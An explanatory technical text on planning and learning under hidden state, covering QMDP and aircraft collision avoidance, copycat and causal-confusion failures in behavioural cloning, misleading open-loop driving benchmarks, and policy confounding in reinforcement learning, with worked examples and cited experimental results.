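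QMDP therefore services the pump when 29.55b exceeds 13.64, or when the belief b exceeds about 0.4615. The belief is 0.459 after 16 runs and 0.464 after 17, so QMDP waits for 17 runs and averages 3.91 a step, while the best schedule waits for four and averages 5.18. At every step, QMDP's calculation includes only one more run with a worn pump, as if the wear would then become visible and lead to a service. But the next run reveals very little unless the pump fails, and QMDP makes the same calculation again.

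Now suppose the plant offers an inspection that takes one step, costs 1 and shows for certain whether the pump is worn. QMDP would never choose the inspection, even if it were free. It assumes the wear will be visible after the next step anyway, so inspecting only wastes time.

A planner that takes account of what it will learn does inspect. Inspecting after every three runs, and servicing the pump only if it is worn, earns 5.40 points a step. That is the most any policy can earn in this plant, and 0.22 more than the best schedule without inspections. After three runs, the estimated probability that the pump is worn is 0.23. Servicing it without inspecting deducts 5 points and takes one step. Inspecting first deducts 1 point and takes one step, and 23% of the time a service must follow, so the average is 2.15 points and 1.23 steps. At 5.40 points a step, the extra 0.23 steps are equivalent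 to 1.24 points, so inspecting first saves about 1.6 points. Inspections would be worth using even if each one deducted up to about 2.2 points.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves a general version of this. If an informative action gains more reward than it gives up, QMDP and similar methods fall short of the optimal value by at least the difference.

### Why the same assumption works for aircraft

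The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is designed to replace the collision avoidance system that airliners use now. Although QMDP is a crude approximation, ACAS X uses it and has gained acceptance as an international standard, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

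Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is closer to certainty equivalence. It uses a single estimate of each aircraft's position and speed, extends the paths in straight lines, and relies on many hand-written rules to make up for the uncertainty it leaves out. It also assumes that pilots follow its instructions. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a conflicting instruction from air traffic control and also descended, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected this and instructed the second crew to climb, but its logic did not allow that change.

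ACAS X does most of its planning before the aircraft takes off. A computer divides the possible encounters into as many as 10 million states and works backwards from the moment of a potential collision, assigning a large penalty to a near miss and a small one to each alert. In the 2012 version, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system updates its estimate of how likely each state is once a second, uses those probabilities to average the table's penalties for each action, and picks the action with the lowest average.

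Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected QMDP to work well here because the choice of advisory hardly affects how uncertain the system is. Telling a pilot to climb doesn't give the sensors a better view, and new measurements arrive every second whatever the pilot does. There is therefore no action like the pump inspection for QMDP to skip. QMDP's assumption that the uncertainty will soon disappear is also much closer to the truth here. For example, if two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, the best choice may be to wait until one is clearly higher before alerting, a delay that TCAS lacks.

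In simulations of realistic encounters with a realistic sensor, the 2011 prototype had about half as many near mid-air collisions as TCAS. It issued alerts in 20% of encounters, and TCAS in 50%. In a harder test of a million encounters, with random accelerations and many head-on approaches, the prototype had 29 near collisions with the realistic sensor and one with a perfect sensor. TCAS had 75 with the realistic sensor. Sensor noise sometimes caused the prototype to estimate the other aircraft's heading incorrectly and fail to alert.

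These results come from the developers' own simulations, and the system depends on what their models include. The 2011 pilot models allowed for pilots who respond late to an advisory or ignore it, but not for pilots who maneuver opposite to it. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that a later version had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts overall, but 38% more during approaches to parallel runways, which their model had not explicitly included.

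### Planning to find out

Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named the general problem *dual control*. An action can steer a system and also probe it to reveal what is hidden. These two purposes may conflict, as when an inspection stops production. Probing has no value in the LQG problem, because every action leaves the controller equally uncertain. It has very little value for ACAS X, but a great deal for the pump and the van.

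Exact dual control requires planning over beliefs, which is the calculation that designers were trying to avoid. Adding a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty takes less computation, but the size of the bonus is hard to choose. For example, the QMDP controller for the pump could add a fixed bonus to the value of inspecting. A bonus of 1 changes nothing. A bonus from 6 to 6.8 produces the best policy, which is to inspect after every three runs. With a bonus of 10, the controller keeps inspecting a new pump and never runs it.

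A planner can also look only a few steps ahead while tracking how the belief will change. This is receding-horizon control applied to beliefs, and it does surprisingly well on the pump. The planners in the table below maximise total reward within their window and replan after every step.

| Planner | What it does | Average reward per step | Average steps between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely state | Never services | 3.33 | 15 |
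| QMDP | Services after 17 runs | 3.91 | 18 |
| Beliefs, two-step window | Services after 9 runs | 4.68 | 24 |
| Best schedule without inspections | Services after 4 runs | 5.18 | 50 |
| Beliefs, three-step window | Inspects after 4 runs | 5.40 | 52 |
| Best policy with inspections | Inspects after 3 runs | 5.40 | 77 |

QMDP has an unlimited horizon but does worse than a planner that looks two steps ahead. Three steps are enough to inspect the pump, service it if necessary and run it again, which makes an inspection worthwhile. The last two rows differ by only 0.003 in average reward, but the three-step planner's pumps fail about one and a half times as often.

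Looking ahead over beliefs soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every action and observation. Sampling planners examine only some of these futures. The best known is POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. Each simulation starts from a hidden state drawn at random from the current belief. The planner tries a sequence of actions, simulates what the agent would observe after each one, and records the total reward in a tree of actions and observations. Over many simulations, it tries the actions that have scored well more often. An inspection can score well in such a tree because the planner can follow it with a service if the pump turns out to be worn, and with a run otherwise.

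POMCP needs only a simulator and can give its best answer when time runs out, but with few simulations it can miss rare hazards. If the belief assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a pedestrian being present and the planner has time for 500 simulations, there is a 61% chance that none of them starts with a pedestrian. The planner then acts as if no pedestrian could be there. Designers can make it sample dangerous states more often and correct the averages for this, but they have to know in advance which states are dangerous.

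### The world moves during the calculation

More simulations also take more time, but in the standard MDP the world does not change while the agent chooses an action. In a real system the world keeps changing, so the observation is already out of date when the action based on it takes effect. This delay, or *latency*, hides part of the present state even if the sensors are perfect.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model in which the agent has exactly one time step to choose its action, while the previous action is still changing the world. Suppose a car gets the same camera image on two occasions, but has already begun to brake on one of them. The car will be in a different place when its next action takes effect, so the best action may differ. An agent that acts on the image alone cannot distinguish the two occasions, a problem called state aliasing.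 Ramstedt and Pal define the state as the latest observed state together with the action already under way, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP again.

They then tested Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used method for learning by trial and error, on simulated control tasks. It did worse in the real-time versions than in the turn-based ones, even though its input included the action already under way. They attribute this to the method having to learn from data how a chosen action carries over to the next step, which the designers already knew. An algorithm with this knowledge built in outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both settings.

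A slow system can lose reward by acting too seldom and by acting on old observations, in addition to the ordinary cost of learning. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this distinction from a 2024 analysis by Riemer and others. If the layers of a neural network work in parallel and each is fast enough, the network can produce an action at every step, which removes the loss from acting too seldom. The loss from old observations remains because each observation still has to pass through every layer before it affects an action.

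Some recent work lets the agent decide how long to plan. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), the world advances at fixed intervals and applies a default action, usually doing nothing, if the agent has not submitted one. The agent can spend longer planning when a better plan is worth the wait. The safety of waiting depends on the default action, since doing nothing may leave a robot arm still but keeps a car rolling towards the van. Language models that reason at length before they act face the same problem. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that their usual training keeps the environment frozen while they reason. This suits coding and most computer use, but not environments that change while the agent reasons.

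Robots increasingly compute their next actions while carrying out earlier ones, which is called *asynchronous inference*. *SmoothRL* (2026) describes it as the standard approach for large general-purpose robot policies. A related method, asynchronous learning, updates the policy while the robot keeps acting. *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot* (2025) reports that asynchronous learning did better than synchronous learning across 100 two-hour runs on a physical robot, mainly because the robot interacted with its environment at shorter intervals.

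Working in parallel keeps the robot moving, but its actions are still based on old observations. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) found that an existing method for fine-tuning robot policies was not effective when applied unchanged under such delays. The paper modifies the method to use the actions the robot has already committed to. Together with the old observation, these actions are a good guide to where the robot will be when its next action begins, but a much poorer guide to what a person nearby has done in the meantime.

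Variable delays make this prediction harder. *SmoothRL* sets a fixed time budget for each computation, based on an upper estimate of how long it will take. If the computation finishes early, the robot waits until the budgeted time has passed before switching to the new actions. This makes the delay predictable, but the robot often acts on an older observation than it needs to.

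## Why do systems trained on expert demonstrations copy the last action instead of looking?

The planners in the previous section start from a model of the world and leave parts of it out. Many driving and robot systems have no such model. Their designers record an expert at work and train a neural network to choose the same actions, a method called *behavioural cloning*. The training data are pairs of an observation o and the action a that the expert took. Training adjusts the policy π to make the total error over all pairs as small as possible:

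Σ ℓ(π(o), a)

Here ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. The method needs no reward and no trial and error, so a partly trained policy doesn't have to drive a car in traffic to learn.

The recordings contain only situations that the expert's driving led to. Once the clone drives, its actions determine what it observes next, and small mistakes can lead it into situations the expert never faced. Researchers call this *distributional shift*, and it explains how a clone can match the expert almost perfectly on recordings and still be unable to drive.

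### One wrong frame

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. The expert brakes in the first 300 frames and accelerates in the next 300. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong in only one of the 600 frames, when the light turns green. On the road there is no expert to copy, so the policy repeats its own last action. Since that action was to brake, it keeps braking and the car never drives off.

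Another policy judges the colour of the light in every frame and is right 98% of the time, with about 12 errors in the 600 frames. It scores worse in training than copying does, but on the road it would pull away almost as soon as the light changed.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turn this into a rule of thumb. Copying has the lower training error when the share of frames where the expert changes its action is smaller than the error of the best driving policy the network can learn. In the example, that share is 0.17% and the error is 2%. They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some other policy might drive well and also have a lower error than copying on the recordings.

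### When more information makes the driving worse

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imagined clones. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the car brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the light is an excellent guide to whether the expert is braking, so the first clone learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the clone brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second clone has less information and drives better, because it has to use the pedestrian as its cue.

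The brake light comes on because the driver brakes. If somebody turned it on by hand, the expert would drive as before, but the clone would brake. This mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause is called *causal confusion*.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five simulated tasks (MountainCar, a one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games, where the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen). Clones given this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action was better at predicting the expert's moves on recordings it hadn't been trained on, but it played worse.

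The researchers added the cue themselves in those tests. They also cite a 2019 driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the extra input was the car's recent path. The clone given the path fitted unseen recordings better than the one without it, but when driving in the game, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Clones can also rely on misleading cues other than past actions. According to *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), a clone trained on ordinary Pong relied partly on the score display. A clone trained with the score hidden played well whether or not the score was visible. The paper proposes hiding randomly chosen objects during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one of them. Across 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen,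 this raised the clones' average from 73% of a human player's score to 106%.

### Testing for copying

Most systems do not receive their previous action as an input, but they can often infer it from what they observe. For example, two consecutive camera frames show whether a car is moving, and so whether it was braking. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the tendency to copy the previous action the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its recent observations.

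One test for this copying used six robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policies could observe the positions of the robot's joints but not their speeds, so a single frame left out important parts of the state. A second frame should have helped.

The test for copying uses a small, separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine, without any observations. If this network predicts the clone more accurately than it predicts the expert, the clone is repeating itself too much. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 8.60 × 10⁻³ for the expert and 1.07 × 10⁻³ for the clone. The clone was more predictable than the expert in all six tasks, and it tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward in tasks where this difference was larger. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell. Some clones of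 HalfCheetah never started to move.

One remedy trains three networks. An encoder turns the recent frames into a compact set of features, and a decoder chooses an action from those features. A third network, the adversary, receives the features and the expert's current action and tries to predict the previous action. Training rewards the encoder for making the adversary fail. The decoder needs the information that the two actions share, and the encoder gains nothing by removing it because the adversary already has the current action. A penalty also limits how much information the features carry.

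| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The table gives the average reward per run. Even without the remedy, the second frame helped in five of the six tasks, so copying does not always cancel out the benefit of memory. But the remedy's gains show how much of that benefit copying had removed. In Humanoid, every version scored far below the expert, so copying was probably not the main difficulty there. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement from the remedy when the observations were images.

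### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of the problem in a policy with no memory. They trained policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to imitate a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. Each policy received one camera image, the car's current speed and a direction such as "turn left".

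In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame. Models trained on these recordings could infer the last action well enough from the car's speed, and they learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*.

In one driving study, more training data made the copying worse. Researchers trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the test drives that failed because the car stood still, with no attempt to accelerate, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of data. In heavy traffic and unfamiliar surroundings, ten hours usually gave the best results. The likely reason is that most of the extra hours repeat ordinary driving, so the rare moments when the driver changes action make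 up an even smaller share of the training data.

A partial remedy was to train the same network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so it would learn what a road looks like when a car ought to be moving. In a new town with new weather and no traffic, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic, the rate rose from 13% to 24%, and some cars still failed to restart.

The keyframe paper by Wen and colleagues presents a training method meant to discourage copying. The method first trains a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. Frames where this network is badly wrong are usually those where the expert reacted to something, such as a light turning green. The method then gives these frames more weight when training the clone. The paper tests the method in CARLA's densest traffic, with and without the car's speed as an input. The figures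 are the percentage of test drives completed.

| Policy | With speed input | Without speed input |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Several frames | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Several frames with extra weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |

When speed was an input, the remedy only brought the clone with memory back to the level of the clone without memory. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed was most of the useful information in the earlier frames in this test. When speed was not an input, memory was essential, and the remedy clearly improved performance. However, when the researchers set the weights too high, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane.

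Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, changed the structure of the policy instead. One network receives the recent frames and learns to predict how much the expert's action will change from the last step to this one. The last action helps little with this prediction. A second network receives the current frame and features from the first network, and chooses the action. In CARLA's dense traffic, without the speed input, this raised the number of successful drives out of 100 from 34.1 to 52.0, compared with 41.9 for the keyframe method.

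They also tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going, and replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one. The car then appeared to be standing still, though the road ahead was the same. This apparent standstill made the ordinary clone switch to stopping in 40.9% of cases, compared with 23.0% for the keyframe method and 16.2% for the new one.

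These driving experiments used fairly small image networks and a simulator with just over four kilometres of road across two towns, so they leave open whether the much larger robot and driving models of 2025 and 2026 still copy the last action. The rule of thumb about changing frames suggests that a larger model could do better, since it may learn to interpret the road accurately enough to outperform copying in training. But Codevilla and colleagues' results suggest that adding more hours of the same kind of driving will not be enough. A cloned policy that receives the actions it has already committed to, like some of the robot policies in the previous section, would not even have to infer its last action. Repeating the current frame in place of earlier ones would be an easy test for copying in any model that uses several frames.

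### When the expert knows more than the learner

A clone can also fail because the expert's choice depended on something the clone cannot observe. Suppose an expert can see behind the parked van described in the first section. The expert brakes at 6 metres per second squared if a pedestrian is there, as happens in 20% of the recordings, and otherwise doesn't brake. The clone's camera shows the same view of the van whether or not a pedestrian is behind it.

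If training minimises squared error, the clone learns the expert's average braking, so it brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared for every van. That is too weak to save a pedestrian and unnecessary when nobody is there. If training minimises absolute error, as Codevilla and colleagues' did, the clone learns the median and doesn't brake at all.

Under squared error, the best prediction of the expert's action is its average over the hidden possibilities, weighted by how likely each is given everything the learner has observed so far. Memory helps if the past contains clues to what the expert knew. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a method that explicitly targets this average.

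They distinguish what only the expert can see from noise that the expert can't observe either. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices using their knowledge of seasons and events, and fluctuating operating costs then push the actual prices up or down. If those fluctuations also affect what the learner observes, an ordinary clone will learn some of the noise as if the expert had intended it. Their method assumes that the noise has no effect after a known number of steps, and uses only records older than that to separate it from the expert's intention. It did better than earlier methods in simulations, but its target is still the expert's action averaged over whatever only the expert could see.

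The two-door tiger problem from the first section shows how badly such an average can perform. Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the rewards are 10 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for each listen. An expert who can see through the doors always picks the prize and never listens. The expert opens the left door in half the recordings and the right door in the other half, so the clone picks at random and earns an average of −45. More recordings wouldn't teach the clone to listen, because the expert doesn't listen in any of them. The earlier policy of listening until one side is two ahead finds the prize about 97% of the time, using 2.7 listens on average, and earns about 4.

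If the clone is a robot that steers −1 for the left door and +1 for the right, minimising the squared error gives 0, so the robot heads for the wall between the doors, which the expert never did.

Memory can add a second mistake. Suppose the doors are ten steps away. In the recordings, the expert's first step reveals where the prize is, so a clone with memory learns to keep going the way it started. When it acts on its own, it picks its first step at random and then treats that step as evidence of where the prize is.

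### Asking the expert, or trying things out

Some of these faults disappear if training includes situations that the clone's own actions lead to. Stéphane Ross and others published a widely used method for this, DAgger, in 2011. The clone acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the clone trains again on the old and new data together.

In the ten-step version of the tiger problem, the robot sets off towards the tiger half the time, and the expert labels those steps "turn round". The robot's direction therefore no longer predicts the right action. If the tiger growls when the robot comes close, the robot also learns from these labels to turn back when it hears a growl. It couldn't learn this from the original recordings, because the expert never went near the tiger.

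The expert still never recommends listening at the start, because the expert can see the tiger. A learner that can try actions and receive the reward can discover that listening leads to more reward. It will probably open the tiger's door many times first, so this is practical only in a simulator or where mistakes do little harm.

Additional expert labels helped much more in one test than in another. In Walker2D, Wen and colleagues report that 1,000 expert labels raised the reward from the ordinary clone's 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. In the keyframe experiments on CARLA without the speed input, a DAgger clone with 120,000 labels completed 28.3% of drives, compared with 25.7% for the ordinary clone.

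de Haan and colleagues used experience more selectively. They trained one policy to work with any subset of its inputs, and then searched for the subset that contained the true causes of the expert's actions. When they judged each subset by the reward it earned, a few dozen trial runs were enough to correct most of the damage in MountainCar and Hopper, and the method also improved play in all three Atari games. Judging the subsets by how well they agreed with the expert's answers worked in the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games. Their explanation is that agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for doing the task well.

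### Why recorded driving hides the problem

The same weakness affects how researchers test these systems. In an *open-loop* evaluation, a policy proposes actions for recorded scenes, and a program compares them with what the human driver did. The policy's proposals don't change the recording. In a *closed-loop* evaluation, the policy drives, in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. Repeating the last action scores well in open-loop tests for the same reason it does in training.

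Much driving research has relied on open-loop tests with nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. These tests commonly measure the distance between the car's planned and recorded positions over the next three seconds. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simple network that used data such as the car's past path and speed, with no camera or other view of the road. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners with cameras.

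Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path might reveal part of the answer, because a human driver had produced it. They removed it and kept only the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, and a command such as "turn left". The average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, two leading camera-based planners, when they also received the car's own motion. The rate of collisions with recorded obstacles was between 0.33% and 0.37% for all three.

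One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where repeating the last action is usually right. When Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blanks, it could no longer detect any objects, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the images had some use. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres.

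The ranking changed when Li and colleagues measured how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road. This happened in 2.93% of cases for the network without cameras, compared with 1.59% for UniAD and 2.47% for VAD. Teaching their own camera-based planner to recognise the road layout reduced its collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%, but its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89% because turns made up only 13% of the test. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate would have removed this feature, even though it helped most where the planner needed to see the road.

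Li and colleagues ran no closed-loop test, so their results show that a planner can get these scores without looking at the road, but not how badly each planner would drive. They also point out that simulators are flawed too, because simulated traffic and images differ from real ones. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as fast and blames the misleading results on the choice of test data and scores.

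The copying experiments partly support that defence. In CARLA with the speed input, the clone that saw several frames predicted the expert's actions better than the one-frame clone on ordinary frames, but worse on frames where the expert's action changed. Scoring the clones only on the frames where the action changed would have correctly identified the one-frame clone as the better driver.

Even so, low error on recordings can be a poor guide to performance. In Hopper, a version of the 2020 remedy that used only the adversary predicted the expert's actions with more than ten times the squared error of the ordinary clone. But when each policy controlled the robot, the adversary-only version earned 683 points and the ordinary clone earned 293.

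## How can an agent's own habits make it ignore what it needs?

The clones in the previous section learned misleading cues from recordings of an expert. An agent trained by *reinforcement learning* collects its own data through trial and error, but it can learn misleading cues too. Once it settles into a routine, that routine can make unrelated facts occur together. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

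### A maze with a signal at the start

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which goal is correct. It earns 1 point for reaching that goal, loses 1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 for every step. The signal never appears again, but the agent can always see its own location and can remember earlier observations.

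At first the agent wanders, so it could be anywhere in the maze after either signal, and it has to remember which one it saw. With practice, it may start taking the upper path whenever the signal is green and the lower path whenever it is purple. Being on the upper path then means the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time. This works only if the two paths don't overlap.

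Suau and colleagues then tested the trained agents in a maze with a patch of ice that makes them slip from the upper path to the lower one, or from the lower to the upper. After a green signal, an agent that remembers the signal can still head for the green goal, but one that goes by its location will head for the purple goal and lose a point. The agent could have made the same detour in the original maze by choosing to move down twice, so the ice doesn't create a new kind of situation.

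The ability to cope with such detours is called *out-of-trajectory generalisation*, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Suau and colleagues describe an office robot that learns to fetch coffee through a corridor and to make copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. It has learned both errands, but it has never been in the printer room on a coffee errand. A wet floor would be a different kind of problem, because the robot has never driven on one.

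The identical squares in the first section were a case of state aliasing caused by poor sensors. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent receives the information it needs to tell two situations apart but then stops using it.

### When is the location enough?

A *state representation* Φ keeps some of the variables in a state s and drops the rest. For an agent with memory, s includes everything it has observed and done. The representation is *Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and their own next values, for every state and action:

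R(s,a) = R(Φ(s),a)

Pr(Φ(s′)|s,a) = Pr(Φ(s′)|Φ(s),a)

In the maze, the signal and the present location together meet both conditions, and the agent can't drop either one.

A representation is *π-Markov* if the equations hold for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. If π always takes the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, the location alone is π-Markov after the first move. Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a Markov one, and sometimes needs fewer. A π-Markov representation can also contain variables that are otherwise useless. For example, an agent that always starts in the same place and makes the same moves could choose each move by a clock instead of its location.

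To find out whether a representation depends on the agent's routine, one can ask what would happen if something outside the routine set its variables. The *do-operator*, written do(·), stands for such an intervention. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s),a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)),a)

or if the intervention changes the probabilities of the next Φ(s′). The left side is the reward when the agent arrives by its own routine. The right side allows for every state with the same values of Φ, including states that the routine never visits.

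In the maze, an agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always earns 1 point. If somebody placed it there, it might earn 1 or lose 1, because the signal could have been either colour. The location therefore passes the test only when combined with the signal. The ice is a rough version of this intervention, like turning on the brake light by hand in the previous section.

Suau and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following a policy needs only part of a minimal Markov representation, the policy confounds that part. If interventions made no difference, that part would already be Markov, and the full representation would not be minimal.

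An agent's own routine can create a misleading cue. In the Frozen T-Maze, the upper path becomes linked to green only after the agent has formed its routine. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), by contrast, the misleading link was already in the training questions, and a developer could find it by examining them before training. Factual questions came with a particular tag and usually called for a web search, while maths questions called for Python code. When a maths question carried the tag, the trained agent searched the web.

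Relying on such links can help when memory is scarce. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when it could see the shortest path than an agent with 64 weights that saw no path. In another test, the agent left a fading trail as it moved, and seeing the trail let a smaller agent do at least as well as a larger one without it. The agents received no reward for leaving or following a trail. In the T-Maze, the agent's location likewise records the signal, but the ice can make that record wrong.

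### Tests in three small worlds

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and DQN, in three grid worlds and averaged the results over ten random seeds. PPO is *on-policy*, so each update uses only data collected with the current policy. DQN is *off-policy*, so it can also learn from data collected with earlier policies, which it stores in a *replay buffer*. During training, they regularly tested each agent in a changed version of its world that forced it off its usual path.

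| World | What the agent can ignore on its usual path | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal at the start | Ice moves the agent to the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has the key | It starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Which of two rows it is in | A diversion sign forces it into the bottom row |

In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It sees only its location, so it has to remember whether it has the key. In training, it always has the key by the third cell on its way to the door, so it can learn to rely on its location instead of its memory.

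In Diversion, the agent's observation gives its row and column, so nothing is hidden. It still learns to ignore the row, because its best path stays in the top row. Policy confounding therefore doesn't require partial observability, and better sensors alone would not prevent it.

In all three worlds, PPO's test results improved at first and then got worse as the agent committed to one path. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 steps kept performing optimally in both versions of each world, long after it had settled on a policy. When the buffer held only the latest 10,000 steps, DQN's test results also fell. A small buffer soon holds little except near-identical runs from the latest policies.

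Random actions helped in some cases. In the Frozen T-Maze, PPO's test results no longer fell when the researchers replaced its actions with random ones 20% of the time. DQN still worked with the small buffer if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random. Added noise also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

Figures for a similar corridor in Suau's *Breaking Habits* (2025) suggest why. With two directions to choose from, an agent that follows the best policy but acts at random 20% of the time still makes the right move 90% of the time. It has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the cell next to the door, because getting there without the key takes at least four wrong moves, and occasional random actions rarely produce that many. Even an agent that always moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits.

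More noise might help, but it can change which policy is best, and random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator. Noise can also hide more of the state. Researchers who use Atari games often make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the game less observable, because what happens next depends partly on the previous action.

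Suau and colleagues designed the three worlds to expose policy confounding, and they make no claim about how common it is in realistic settings.

### Why the problem appears late in training

To test whether PPO was ignoring the signal, Suau and colleagues gave its network the last ten observations from a run with a green signal. They then changed the signal to purple, left everything else the same, and measured how much the network's action probabilities changed.

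Before training, the change had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, the agent had learned to use the signal late in the maze, and the change strongly affected its choice in the top right cell. By 30,000 steps this effect was weaker, and by 100,000 it had disappeared because the agent had stopped using the signal there. The effect at the starting cell had kept growing.

A simplified calculation shows why the agent could stop remembering the signal without losing reward. Suppose green and purple are equally likely, and the agent takes its usual path for the signal with probability p. When it is on the upper path, the signal was green with probability p. An agent that remembers the signal earns 1 point at the goal. An agent that relies on its location instead earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so remembering the signal is worth 2(1 − p) points, which falls to zero when p is 1.

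| Chance of taking the usual path | Value of remembering the signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Early in training, forgetting the signal lowers the agent's reward, and updates correct the mistake. This correction stops once the agent has a fixed routine, because forgetting no longer affects its reward. Most of the training data then comes from the same few runs, and Suau and colleagues suggest that the network may forget that the signal mattered under earlier policies. An agent that stored a separate value for every state in a table would be much less prone to this, because updating one entry would not change the others.

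The agent therefore loses the signal at about the time its training reward is highest. A developer who monitors only that reward gets no warning, and training longer as a precaution may make the agent worse at handling detours. Regular tests with forced detours would reveal the change.

### Giving routine successes less weight

PPO is a *policy-gradient method*, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action the agent tries. The size of the adjustment depends on a weight, which can be Q(s,a), the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s, or the *advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average return the agent expects from that state. Designers usually choose the advantage because it makes updates less noisy. Suau argues in *Breaking Habits* that it also reduces policy confounding.

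If V is estimated from a representation Φ that leaves out part of the state, the advantage becomes

A(s,a) = (1 − P(s,a|Φ(s))) × (Q(s,a) − Q̃)

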